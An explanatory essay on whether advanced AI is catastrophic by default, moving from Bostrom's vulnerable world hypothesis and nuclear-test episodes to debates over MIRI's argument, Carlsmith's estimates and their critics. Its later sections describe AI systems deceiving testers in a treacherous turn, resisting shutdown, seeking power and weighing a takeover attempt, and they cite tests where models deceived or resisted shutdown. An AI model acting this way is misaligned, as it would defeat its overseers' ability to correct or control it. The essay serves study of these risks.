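# Is Advanced AI Catastrophic by Default? Hidden Risk, Self-Improvement and the Pressure to Keep Building

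## What it means for a technology to be catastrophic by default

A technology is catastrophic by default if developing it in the ordinary way ends in disaster unless people take extraordinary precautions. Its developers don't have to intend the disaster. Physicists building a bomb to win a war might set the air on fire because of an error in their calculations. They might also know that the air could catch fire and test the bomb anyway, because the enemy is building one too. Much of the debate over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether AI is catastrophic by default.

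Calling an outcome the "default" always assumes certain background conditions, such as the laws in force, the rivalries between states and the amount of testing that engineers normally do. If these conditions change, the default outcome may change too.

### The urn of inventions

The standard account of such technologies comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea or invention. Most of the balls drawn have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. People cannot put a ball back in the urn,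 because they cannot un-invent a technology.

The definition counts only harm to the civilization that invents the technology. It therefore excludes European ships and weapons, which were ruinous for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, because those peoples had not invented them. Bostrom's closest examples of self-inflicted ruin are local, such as that of Easter Island, whose people, by one account, cut down their own forests and then suffered environmental collapse.

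The simplest version of the urn metaphor fits only some dangers, because it treats the color of each ball as a complete surprise, and real inventors often have clues. Bostrom therefore suggests imagining that the balls' texture correlates with their color and that many prospectors have their arms in the urn. One of them might pull out a ball that feels black for fear that another will get it first.

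The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point attain a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

Bostrom uses the phrase "semi-anarchic default condition" for three features of the present world order. The first is a limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes. The second is a limited capacity for global governance. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, above all where states believe their vital security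 interests are at stake. The third is diversity of motives. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so harmed them greatly. Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the lack of a government above states. Bostrom's term also covers states' incomplete control over the people within them, as when murder continues even in well-run countries that try hard to prevent it.

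"Devastation" means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP that lasts longer than a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of the population. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom mentions a version of the hypothesis that sets the threshold at human extinction, but he chose a lower one because he wanted to know when the danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic changes in policing and world government. People might accept such changes to avert something well short of extinction.

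The hypothesis is that if technological development continues and the semi-anarchic condition persists, the probability of civilizational devastation comes close to 1 at some level of technology. How likely the condition is to persist remains an open question. Suppose that devastation has a 95 percent chance if the condition persists and a 5 percent chance if civilization leaves it in time. If the chance of leaving in time is 50 percent, the overall chance of devastation is also 50 percent. If the chance of leaving in time is 90 percent, the overall chance of devastation is 14 percent, although the hypothesis is equally true in both cases. Bostrom writes that it "does not imply that civilization is doomed". He regards its truth as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false.

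### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts black balls by how the damage comes about and illustrates each type with a scenario, usually one that changes some fact of history or physics.

*Easy nukes* illustrates the Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that a few ill-intentioned people could cause it. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb from it required several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could have made one by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Almost nobody would want to destroy a city, but Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which in a world of eight billion comes to more than 8,000 people. A technology that does more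 harm per use can be catastrophic even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but civilization probably would not survive if the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can cause devastation, and ordinary motives push them toward it. The example is a *safe first strike*. Nuclear strategists widely attribute the relative stability of the later Cold War to each superpower's ability to retaliate after an attack, particularly with missile submarines that the other side could not find. If a technology made submarines easy to track, and nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond, whichever side struck first would survive more or less unscathed and the other would be destroyed. Even a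 leader who dreaded war would then have a reason to start one, because the other side's leader might strike first out of the same fear.

In *worse global warming*, the Type-2b case, no single actor can do much damage. Bostrom supposes that the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so that the world faces a temperature rise of 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3. Every driver and every factory adds a negligible amount to total emissions and gains something by doing so. Bostrom guesses that even a small saving, perhaps less than 1 percent of annual income, would induce half of humanity to take such an action.

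A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk. Bostrom's example, *surprising strangelets*, comes from a debate about particle colliders. Ordinary matter contains two types of quark, "up" and "down", and physicists have speculated about strange matter, which contains a third. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, lists five conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable, it would have to form negatively charged lumps (strangelets), and a collider would have to be able to make one. The strangelet would then have to survive being slowed down by surrounding matter, and fuse with one atomic nucleus after another until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing, but Kent thinks the last two are plausible if the first three hold. In Bostrom's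 scenario all five hold, and a normally responsible laboratory destroys the planet after giving its experiment a normal amount of scrutiny. Bostrom notes that Type-0 can be viewed as the limiting case of Type-1, where the number of ill-intentioned people required is zero.

### Two nuclear episodes

People worried about hidden risks in inventions before advanced AI. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project (the American program to build an atomic bomb), thought that a nuclear explosion would produce temperatures like those at the center of the sun and might therefore start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the surrounding air or water. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, informed his superior and ordered calculations.

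Such a fire could spread only if nitrogen fusion in each newly heated region of air released more energy than the region lost. The calculations showed that it would not. According to the 1946 report that summarized them, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses to radiation exceed the gains from the reactions at any temperature. The three physicists who wrote the report still called further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation. By then, the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, had taken place without igniting the atmosphere.

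Accounts differ on how much risk the scientists believed they were taking. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Compton reportedly told her that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had proved greater than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance came out slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, rejected this: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Kent found no basis for a probability in the written analysis, and when he approached Bethe through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Still, Compton seems never to have corrected the interview, and Kent infers that he probably did say it. The number is some evidence of how much risk to the whole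 planet one project leader thought acceptable in wartime, but not of how large the risk was.

In the second episode, the calculation was wrong. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a thermonuclear device, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The designers had assumed that only one of the fuel's two lithium isotopes, lithium-6 (40 percent of the lithium, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*), would contribute to the reaction, but lithium-7 contributed more energy than lithium-6 did. Fallout reached inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the boat's crew died. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) reports that more than 230 people were evacuated and that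 Rongelap, one of the atolls, became uninhabitable.

The designers' best estimate of the yield was badly wrong because they had left out a reaction that mattered, but they had allowed for the possibility of error, at least in the yield. The usual account of experts caught entirely unawares therefore goes too far. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, cites a radiotelegram sent eleven days before the test in which the designers gave, for safety purposes, an upper limit as high as the 15 megatons they eventually got. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific task group, had already based the safety distances for aircraft on a still higher figure, which may have saved lives. Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that the inhabited atolls would have received fallout even at the predicted yield, since a 7-megaton test later in the series produced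 a cloud of much the same size.

For a risk of planetary destruction, that sort of allowance is much harder to make. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo as one of their examples and explain the general difficulty with a little probability theory. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

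A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument contains no mistake. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times the reported figure and nearly all of the total risk.

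Particle physics supplied a real case of a flawed safety argument. An influential analysis of the strangelet risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine at Brookhaven in New York State, put the danger below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being unsound, which is far higher than the risk it estimated. The argument did contain a gap. It relied on the survival of planets and stars under natural bombardment by cosmic rays, but the survival of our own planet is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody is left to make observations on the planets that perish. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was even lower, under one in a trillion per year,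 so the mistake had concealed no danger. Correcting for faulty arguments matters much only when the claimed probability is tiny, and it hardly changes a risk that experts already put at 10 percent.

### When the makers know

Bostrom combines the two episodes in a scenario he calls "Castle Bravissimo". In it, the atmosphere really is flammable, and this is as easy to overlook as the contribution of lithium-7, so life on Earth ends in 1945. At first sight this is a perfect example of a Type-0 vulnerability, since nobody wanted or foresaw the outcome.

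Bostrom thinks the example is less clear-cut than it looks, and changes one detail to show why. Suppose careful calculation had shown a 1 percent chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and it was known that settling the question would take another ten years of study. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wished that all of humanity could wait. But they feared a German bomb and could not count on Hitler to hold back because of a 1 percent risk, so they might have decided to test. If the atmosphere had then caught fire, it would have been an accident in the everyday sense, but the people in charge would have known the danger and gone ahead because of their strategic situation.

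For this reason Bostrom defines "inadvertent" strictly in his definition of Type-0. The disaster must result from bad luck, which includes miscalculation, and not from a failure to coordinate. Even if the key actors were adequately coordinated, they would still choose to use the technology, wrongly believing that its benefits outweighed its harms. The 1 percent version of Castle Bravissimo does not meet this definition and belongs under Type-2a, because countries have a real incentive to risk the harm, even though it is not certain to occur. Bostrom calls such a harm a risk externality because the country that tests gets the strategic benefit, while everybody, including people in neutral countries, bears the risk of dying.

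A rough calculation shows how much the decision to test depends on the rival. Let r be the chance of ignition, q the amount by which testing lowers the chance of a Nazi nuclear monopoly, and m the badness of that monopoly as a fraction of the badness of ending all life. A leader who only compares expected losses will test if r is less than q × m. If r is 1 percent and q is 20 percent, that leader will test if they think the monopoly is more than one-twentieth as bad as the end of life on Earth. If both sides could commit to waiting ten years, and each could verify that the other was waiting, q would drop to zero for that time and the argument for testing would disappear. Such an agreement would not help with the surprising strangelets, because in that case neither side knows of any reason to wait.

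Bostrom says only that real leaders might have accepted a 1 percent risk. Compton's reported limit of three in a million is more than 3,000 times stricter, and he told Buck that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. But the Manhattan Project showed that a rivalry can sustain work even when the rival is weaker than people fear. Germany had mostly given up on building a bomb by 1942, according to Inside Science, and many of the project's scientists who had justified their work by the German threat carried on after Germany's defeat.

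Even the strangelet case does not fit perfectly into one type. Bostrom concedes in a note that the officials who fund colliders may care more about satisfying curiosity than taxpayers do, and that nations compete for scientific prestige. The two types have no sharp boundary, and classifying a case depends on whether well-coordinated actors with the same information would still have gone ahead.

The same distinction applies to machines more capable than their makers. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, and the worry is that people might be unable to stop or correct a misaligned superintelligence. Tegmark has explicitly drawn the parallel with 1945. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) reports that he wants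 AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans will lose control of a superintelligence. He hopes that a figure agreed among several companies would create the political will for global safety rules.

Such a figure would make the risk known, but the risk was also known in the 1 percent version of Castle Bravissimo. In note 29 of his paper, attached to the passage on that version, Bostrom suggests that a race to develop superintelligence could become a real-world Type-2a vulnerability. He writes that, in unfavorable circumstances, competition could force the leading developer to choose between launching its own AI before it is safe and giving up its lead to another developer willing to take greater risks.

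## The argument that superintelligence ends in catastrophe unless something prevents it

The leading developer's choice in Bostrom's race is terrible only if a superintelligence would be dangerous without special care to make it safe. Bostrom had argued earlier that it would be, in a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* titled "Is the default outcome doom?". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, gave a much more pessimistic version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's essay *The Problem*, from the same year, covers much of the same material more briefly.

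### The argument in five steps

1. Developers build AI systems that outperform people and pursue goals. MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to surpassing every human player in three days. In this argument, a system pursues a goal if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a particular outcome, whether or not it has feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish does this on a board: if an opponent blocks its plan, it finds another way to win. Companies want AI that can complete long projects in an unpredictable world, and MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal.

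2. Training does not reliably fix which goals these are. Developers do not write goals into a modern AI. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains, they begin with billions of random numbers, called weights, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights, a little at a time, until the outputs are good. The procedure selects for behavior, and many different goals can produce the same behavior. On a page of their book's online supplement about why an AI might not end up with the aims its developers had in mind, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. It might end up with a preference for smooth arm movements, bright colors or approving looks. Their main analogy is evolution, which favored people who sought out energy-rich food but did so by giving them a taste for sugar, and people now satisfy that taste with sucralose, which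 contains no energy. Bostrom's version of this step is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent system need not be a benevolent one.

3. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without being shut down. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else, and Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to share certain instrumental ones. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the supplement's page about *Instrumental Convergence*, compare this to driving: people have different destinations, but almost everyone has to stop for fuel. An AI cannot finish its task after its operators shut it down, and it will stop working toward its present goal if they give it a new one. Energy, materials and computing power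 help with almost anything. A superintelligence would also have a reason to keep people from building a second one with different goals. It would not need to hate anyone. People depend on the same land and energy, and MIRI compares their position to that of crabgrass on a construction site.

4. A system that recognizes this may behave well until it is strong enough not to need to. Bostrom, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the 2014 book, calls this the treacherous turn. Researchers test an AI in a closed environment and release it if it cooperates, but a system with harmful goals also has a reason to cooperate, because that is how it gets released. The turn can happen without any earlier pretense, too. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy might for a long time do so by giving good answers and earning money. Then it becomes capable enough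 to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do the job better.

5. People then cannot correct it. Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that it could shape the future without anyone's consent. MIRI's minimum picture of superintelligence is a small nation of brilliant scientists who think at 10,000 times human speed, and so get through about two hundred years of thought each week. Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong. MIRI's worry is that nobody would be left to fix anything after the first serious failure.

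How quickly an AI could become that strong depends largely on whether AI systems can speed up their own improvement. The argument does not require this, but rapid improvement leaves people less time to notice a problem.

The treacherous turn makes the argument hard to test. Suppose a tester thinks a system is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and knows that a safe system would always pass the test. If an unsafe system would pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 50 percent to 9 percent. If an unsafe system would pass 99 percent of the time, the probability stays at almost 50 percent. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to the 2025 book, that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no testable theory at all. That goes a little too far, because an AI capable enough to have a reason to deceive its testers, but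 too weak to do it well, should sometimes get caught. MIRI points to experiments from 2024 in which this seems to have happened. It is much harder to say what observation would count against the argument once a system is smarter than its testers.

### Near-certainty and Carlsmith's 5 percent

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Bostrom's 2014 book reached a weaker conclusion, summarized in the argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* as the claim that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an explosion in machine intelligence. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a reviewer who agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say complains that they prove much less than they claim in their book, because they argue for three premises and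 leave two equally important ones implicit.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) tried to make all the premises explicit and assign a probability to each. The paper considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans. They also understand, reasonably accurately, what they could achieve by gaining power over people. The table gives his probability for each premise, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

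| What happens by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
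| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

Two of the 40 percent estimates do the most to lower the total. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but thought it might be much easier to build one that would not do so in the circumstances it actually meets. Developers would be watching for deception, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems. He also saw a wide gap between $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the loss of all human control, and thought people might well respond effectively before things went that far.

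He considered the result imprecise. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent, and his own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10 percent.

MIRI's 90 percent and Carlsmith's 5 percent are estimates of somewhat different things. MIRI assumes that governments do not step in. Carlsmith was forecasting what would happen by 2070, so his estimate includes a 35 percent chance that nobody can build the systems by then, and some chance that people react to early accidents. Treating his first two premises as certain and keeping the rest of his 2021 figures gives about 10 percent, still far below 90. For six equally likely premises to give 90 percent, each would have to be more than 98 percent likely.

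Carlsmith lists several ways such a calculation can mislead. People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so the total tends to fall as the number of premises grows. Someone who never goes above 90 percent cannot get a total above 53 percent from six premises, or above 35 percent from ten. People also struggle to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true, so they treat the premises as less connected than they are. Suppose controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of three premises is 90 percent likely if it is hard and 10 percent likely if it is easy. Each premise alone has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent. The true chance that all three hold is 36.5 percent, because if one holds, control is probably hard and the others probably hold too.

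A catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build the dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith thought this might justify adding a percentage point or two. As a partial check, he compressed the argument into three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He doubted that this proved much, since he was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises. Using fewer premises can also hide how many separate things have to go wrong. He also distrusted his own judgment because detailed visions of the future like this one are generally wrong, and because most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

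### Counting possible goals

The most disputed step in the argument is from "many goals would fit the training" to "training will probably produce a bad one". MIRI compares this to a lottery in which most tickets lose, because most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. Carlsmith used a similar argument in a later report on "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can gain power afterwards. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still do well in training, while an AI that is not scheming needs fairly specific goals, so there are in some sense more schemers than non-schemers that training could produce.

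Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. Suppose developers train a neural network, a program that learns by having its weights adjusted, on 992 problems in adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems, each with 19,999 possible answers. The number of ways to answer them all while getting the 992 training problems right has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of those ways give nonsense for the other problems. By the logic of counting, training should produce a network that has memorized its examples and cannot add, but such networks do learn to solve new problems.

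Useless networks of this sort are possible. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to classify their training examples almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training passed close to many of these bad networks but ended at a network that classified 98.5 percent of new examples correctly. Training evidently does not pick at random from all the networks that fit the data.

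Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. It works for the six faces of a die because manufacturers make dice to land on each face equally often. Applied to every angle at which a die could come to rest, it would predict that dice often land balanced on a corner. They also reject the idea that an AI has a separate slot for its goal, where training might insert the wrong one. They think that describing an AI's goals is a way to summarize patterns in its behavior, and that its training data is the best guide to those patterns.

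One reply is that networks generalize well today because researchers spent years finding methods that make them do so. Before that work, it would have been reasonable to worry that networks would just memorize their training data, and nobody has yet done the equivalent work for superintelligence. A stronger reply is that a new addition problem is much like the old ones, but training never gives an AI a real opportunity to take over the world. MIRI argues that giving someone power in a board game while they know you are watching teaches you nothing about whether they would abuse great power. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that networks which do well in training usually do well on fairly different tests too, but doing well on an unfamiliar test is very different from turning down a real chance of power.

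The parody therefore shows that nothing follows from the number of bad goals alone, but it doesn't show that training selects good ones. It also doesn't undermine the comparison with evolution, which rests on an actual case of a selection process producing something other than what it selected for. But that is only one case, and evolution differs from AI training in important ways.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to put part of the argument on a mathematical footing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains their result and why he thinks it falls short. Their model contains an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. They define the power the agent has in a state *s* as

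Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in the present state, and V* is the most reward the agent could collect from there onward. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the agent values later rewards more. E is an average over the rewards the states might have, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. Turner and colleagues prove that if one state offers every option another does, plus others, then shuffling the rewards among the states gives the first state more power than the second at least as often as the reverse. The agent also tends to do best by keeping its options open.

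A simple case shows why this seems to bear on shutdown. Suppose an agent can either shut itself down for good or go to any of 99 other states and stay there. Of all the ways to assign 100 different rewards to these 100 states, 1 percent give shutdown the highest reward. In the other 99 percent, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad responds by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it only does harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 1,000 states in the example above, the best reward falls inside it in 91 percent of arrangements. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would now enter Dreamland, and developers would have an easy solution. One might object that any sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally.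 But then we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states, and the original argument that it will resist shutdown fails as well. Thorstad adds that a real agent acts on the values it has, so its behavior under shuffled values matters only if training might easily have given it those values.

### How much power a system would seek

Thorstad's main criticism, which does not depend on the theorems, is that although more power might well help an AI with most goals, it does not follow that the AI will pursue power, let alone pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs this last claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

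Misalignment also comes in degrees. An AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad thinks no known training failure is close to as severe as the argument requires, and many occurred in very simple systems. In one experiment he describes, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

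Yudkowsky and Soares do have an argument for the stronger claim. They expect an AI to end up with a large mixture of preferences, at least one of which is open-ended, meaning that the AI can always satisfy it a little better by using more matter and energy. One such preference is enough to make the whole mixture impossible to satisfy fully. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay on the 2025 book, replies that this gives the AI some reason to take over, but not necessarily enough of one. The AI may be averse to certain actions, and it may have a lot to lose from a failed attempt. His point can be put as a rough inequality. Let *p* be the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds, *G* what the AI would gain compared with its best cooperative option, *L* what it would lose by failing, and *A* its aversion to the act itself. It will try if

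p × G > (1 − p) × L + A.

If success is certain and the AI has no aversion to the act, any gain, however small, is enough to motivate it. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are in effect assuming this case. In Thorstad's bank robbery example, success is certain but aversion still prevents the crime. Monitoring and restricted access can lower *p* for an AI of intermediate ability. For a superintelligence, *p* might be close to 1 whatever people do, and safety would then depend almost entirely on whether training had produced a strong enough aversion.

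### Whether ordinary training is enough

Some people think the methods developers already use, with ordinary improvements, will make AI systems behave as intended in the situations that matter. This view is often called alignment by default. Thorstad gives one reason to hold it, using a well-known example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the example, an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives tumors to every living person to run more trials. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, it refused on sensible moral grounds. Russell's scenario seems to require a system that takes instructions literally and understands little about morality, whereas language models understand a good deal about it.

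Thorstad's exchange would not reassure MIRI, because an AI can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having the values those answers express. Asking a model what it would do also tests its understanding more than its conduct. The exchange is evidence against the old view that a machine would fail to understand what people mean, but MIRI does not rely on that view. It thinks developers are still very far from being able to give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing, even a badly worded one.

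Carlsmith makes a better case for optimism, though he does not fully accept it himself. AI systems learn from human writing before developers train them to be helpful, so they have concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early on, and those concepts may come to shape their motives. Early humans, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not have made them care about it directly. Fairly basic training has also produced good behavior that carries over, imperfectly, to unfamiliar situations. Models have deceived people and resisted shutdown in tests, but Carlsmith thinks they mostly did so in pursuit of recognizable aims such as finishing a task or being helpful. He thinks people who count such incidents as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the many cases of good behavior as evidence that it is easier than they feared.

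Carlsmith also thinks developers can aim for something less demanding than perfect values. An AI that will reshape the future according to its own values, without accepting correction, needs values that are almost exactly right, and he accepts that current methods cannot produce them. An AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power could have quite strange motives, as long as they lead it to reject dangerous actions in the situations it actually meets. He compares this with image-recognition systems, which can make mistakes no human would make and may still be reliable enough to use. The refusal would work like a person's rule against lying, which forbids telling one lie now even to avoid telling five later.

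Yudkowsky and Soares answer the optimists in their supplement, under the question *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* They argue that an AI that deeply wants to help will act the same in typical conditions as one with odd drives that usually happen to make it helpful. To tell them apart, one has to look at unusual conditions, where Yudkowsky and Soares find AI behavior worrying. Soares returned to the example of food on the Clearer Thinking podcast. Ancestral humans who liked sugar and fat ate healthily, and the gap between what they liked and what was good for them mattered only after people invented fast food. Soares expects the helpfulness of today's AI to break down in a similar way as AI gains new options.

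Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard method that trains an AI to give answers human raters would score highly. It already encourages flattery, and MIRI also argues that it stops working once an AI proposes plans that its raters cannot understand well enough to judge.

Carlsmith concedes much of this. People will want some AI systems to pursue long-term results stubbornly, and any rule against harmful methods will then get in the way of those results. An AI that has to make as much money as possible without breaking the law has a reason to look for harmful methods that the law doesn't cover. The rule would have to hold the first time an AI had a real chance to seize power, because there might not be a second. His hope rests mostly on AI systems of intermediate ability, which might follow instructions about as reliably as today's models and do much of the research needed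 to make their successors safe. MIRI considers plans of that kind unsound. Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote the essay, calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange drives to stop a smarter-than-human AI from seizing power.

The record of good behavior is evidence about systems that people can still supervise and correct. The dispute is over how far it applies to systems that people can't supervise or correct, and neither the food analogy nor the comparison with image recognition settles the dispute.

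### Intelligence and power

An AI that aimed to take over would still need the means to do it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this point in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Human power comes largely from technology and institutions, not just from intelligence. An AI would likewise need access to money, machinery and authority, and people decide how much of these to give it. Companies and governments usually adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They would expect a system to perform well in minor roles first, and they can limit its permissions and monitor what it does. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think safety depends heavily on controls outside the AI and does not require developers to perfect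 its goals.

The treacherous turn directly challenges the idea of testing a system in minor roles first, since a deceptive AI would do well in them on purpose. An AI's permissions may not stay narrow, either. MIRI points out that companies are building AI to have large effects, and so they give it the access it needs. An AI might also get people to act for it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X, which asked its audience for money to hire a server. According to AI Frontiers, it came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. This shows that an AI can attract a lot of money, but it is weak evidence that an AI could turn money into control while governments were trying to stop it.

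MIRI argues that a superintelligence would defeat humanity decisively mainly because it would have better technology, much as a modern army would easily beat one from the eleventh century. But MIRI admits that a civilization thinking 10,000 times faster than ours would not necessarily develop technology 10,000 times faster, because experiments and construction take time. It expects a superintelligence to avoid much of this delay through careful planning, simulations and very small machines that work quickly. How much delay would remain depends on engineering, and we can't work it out just from knowing that the system is highly intelligent.

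*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each stage between a failure of control and extinction needs separate evidence. People live in many places and varied conditions, and some could adapt even after an enormous disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. The paper applies the same standard to permanent disempowerment, but that outcome need not begin with a disaster. People could hand over one important decision after another until they had no realistic way to take them back. Slow-moving institutions protect against a sudden seizure of power, but they offer less protection when they hand over power themselves.

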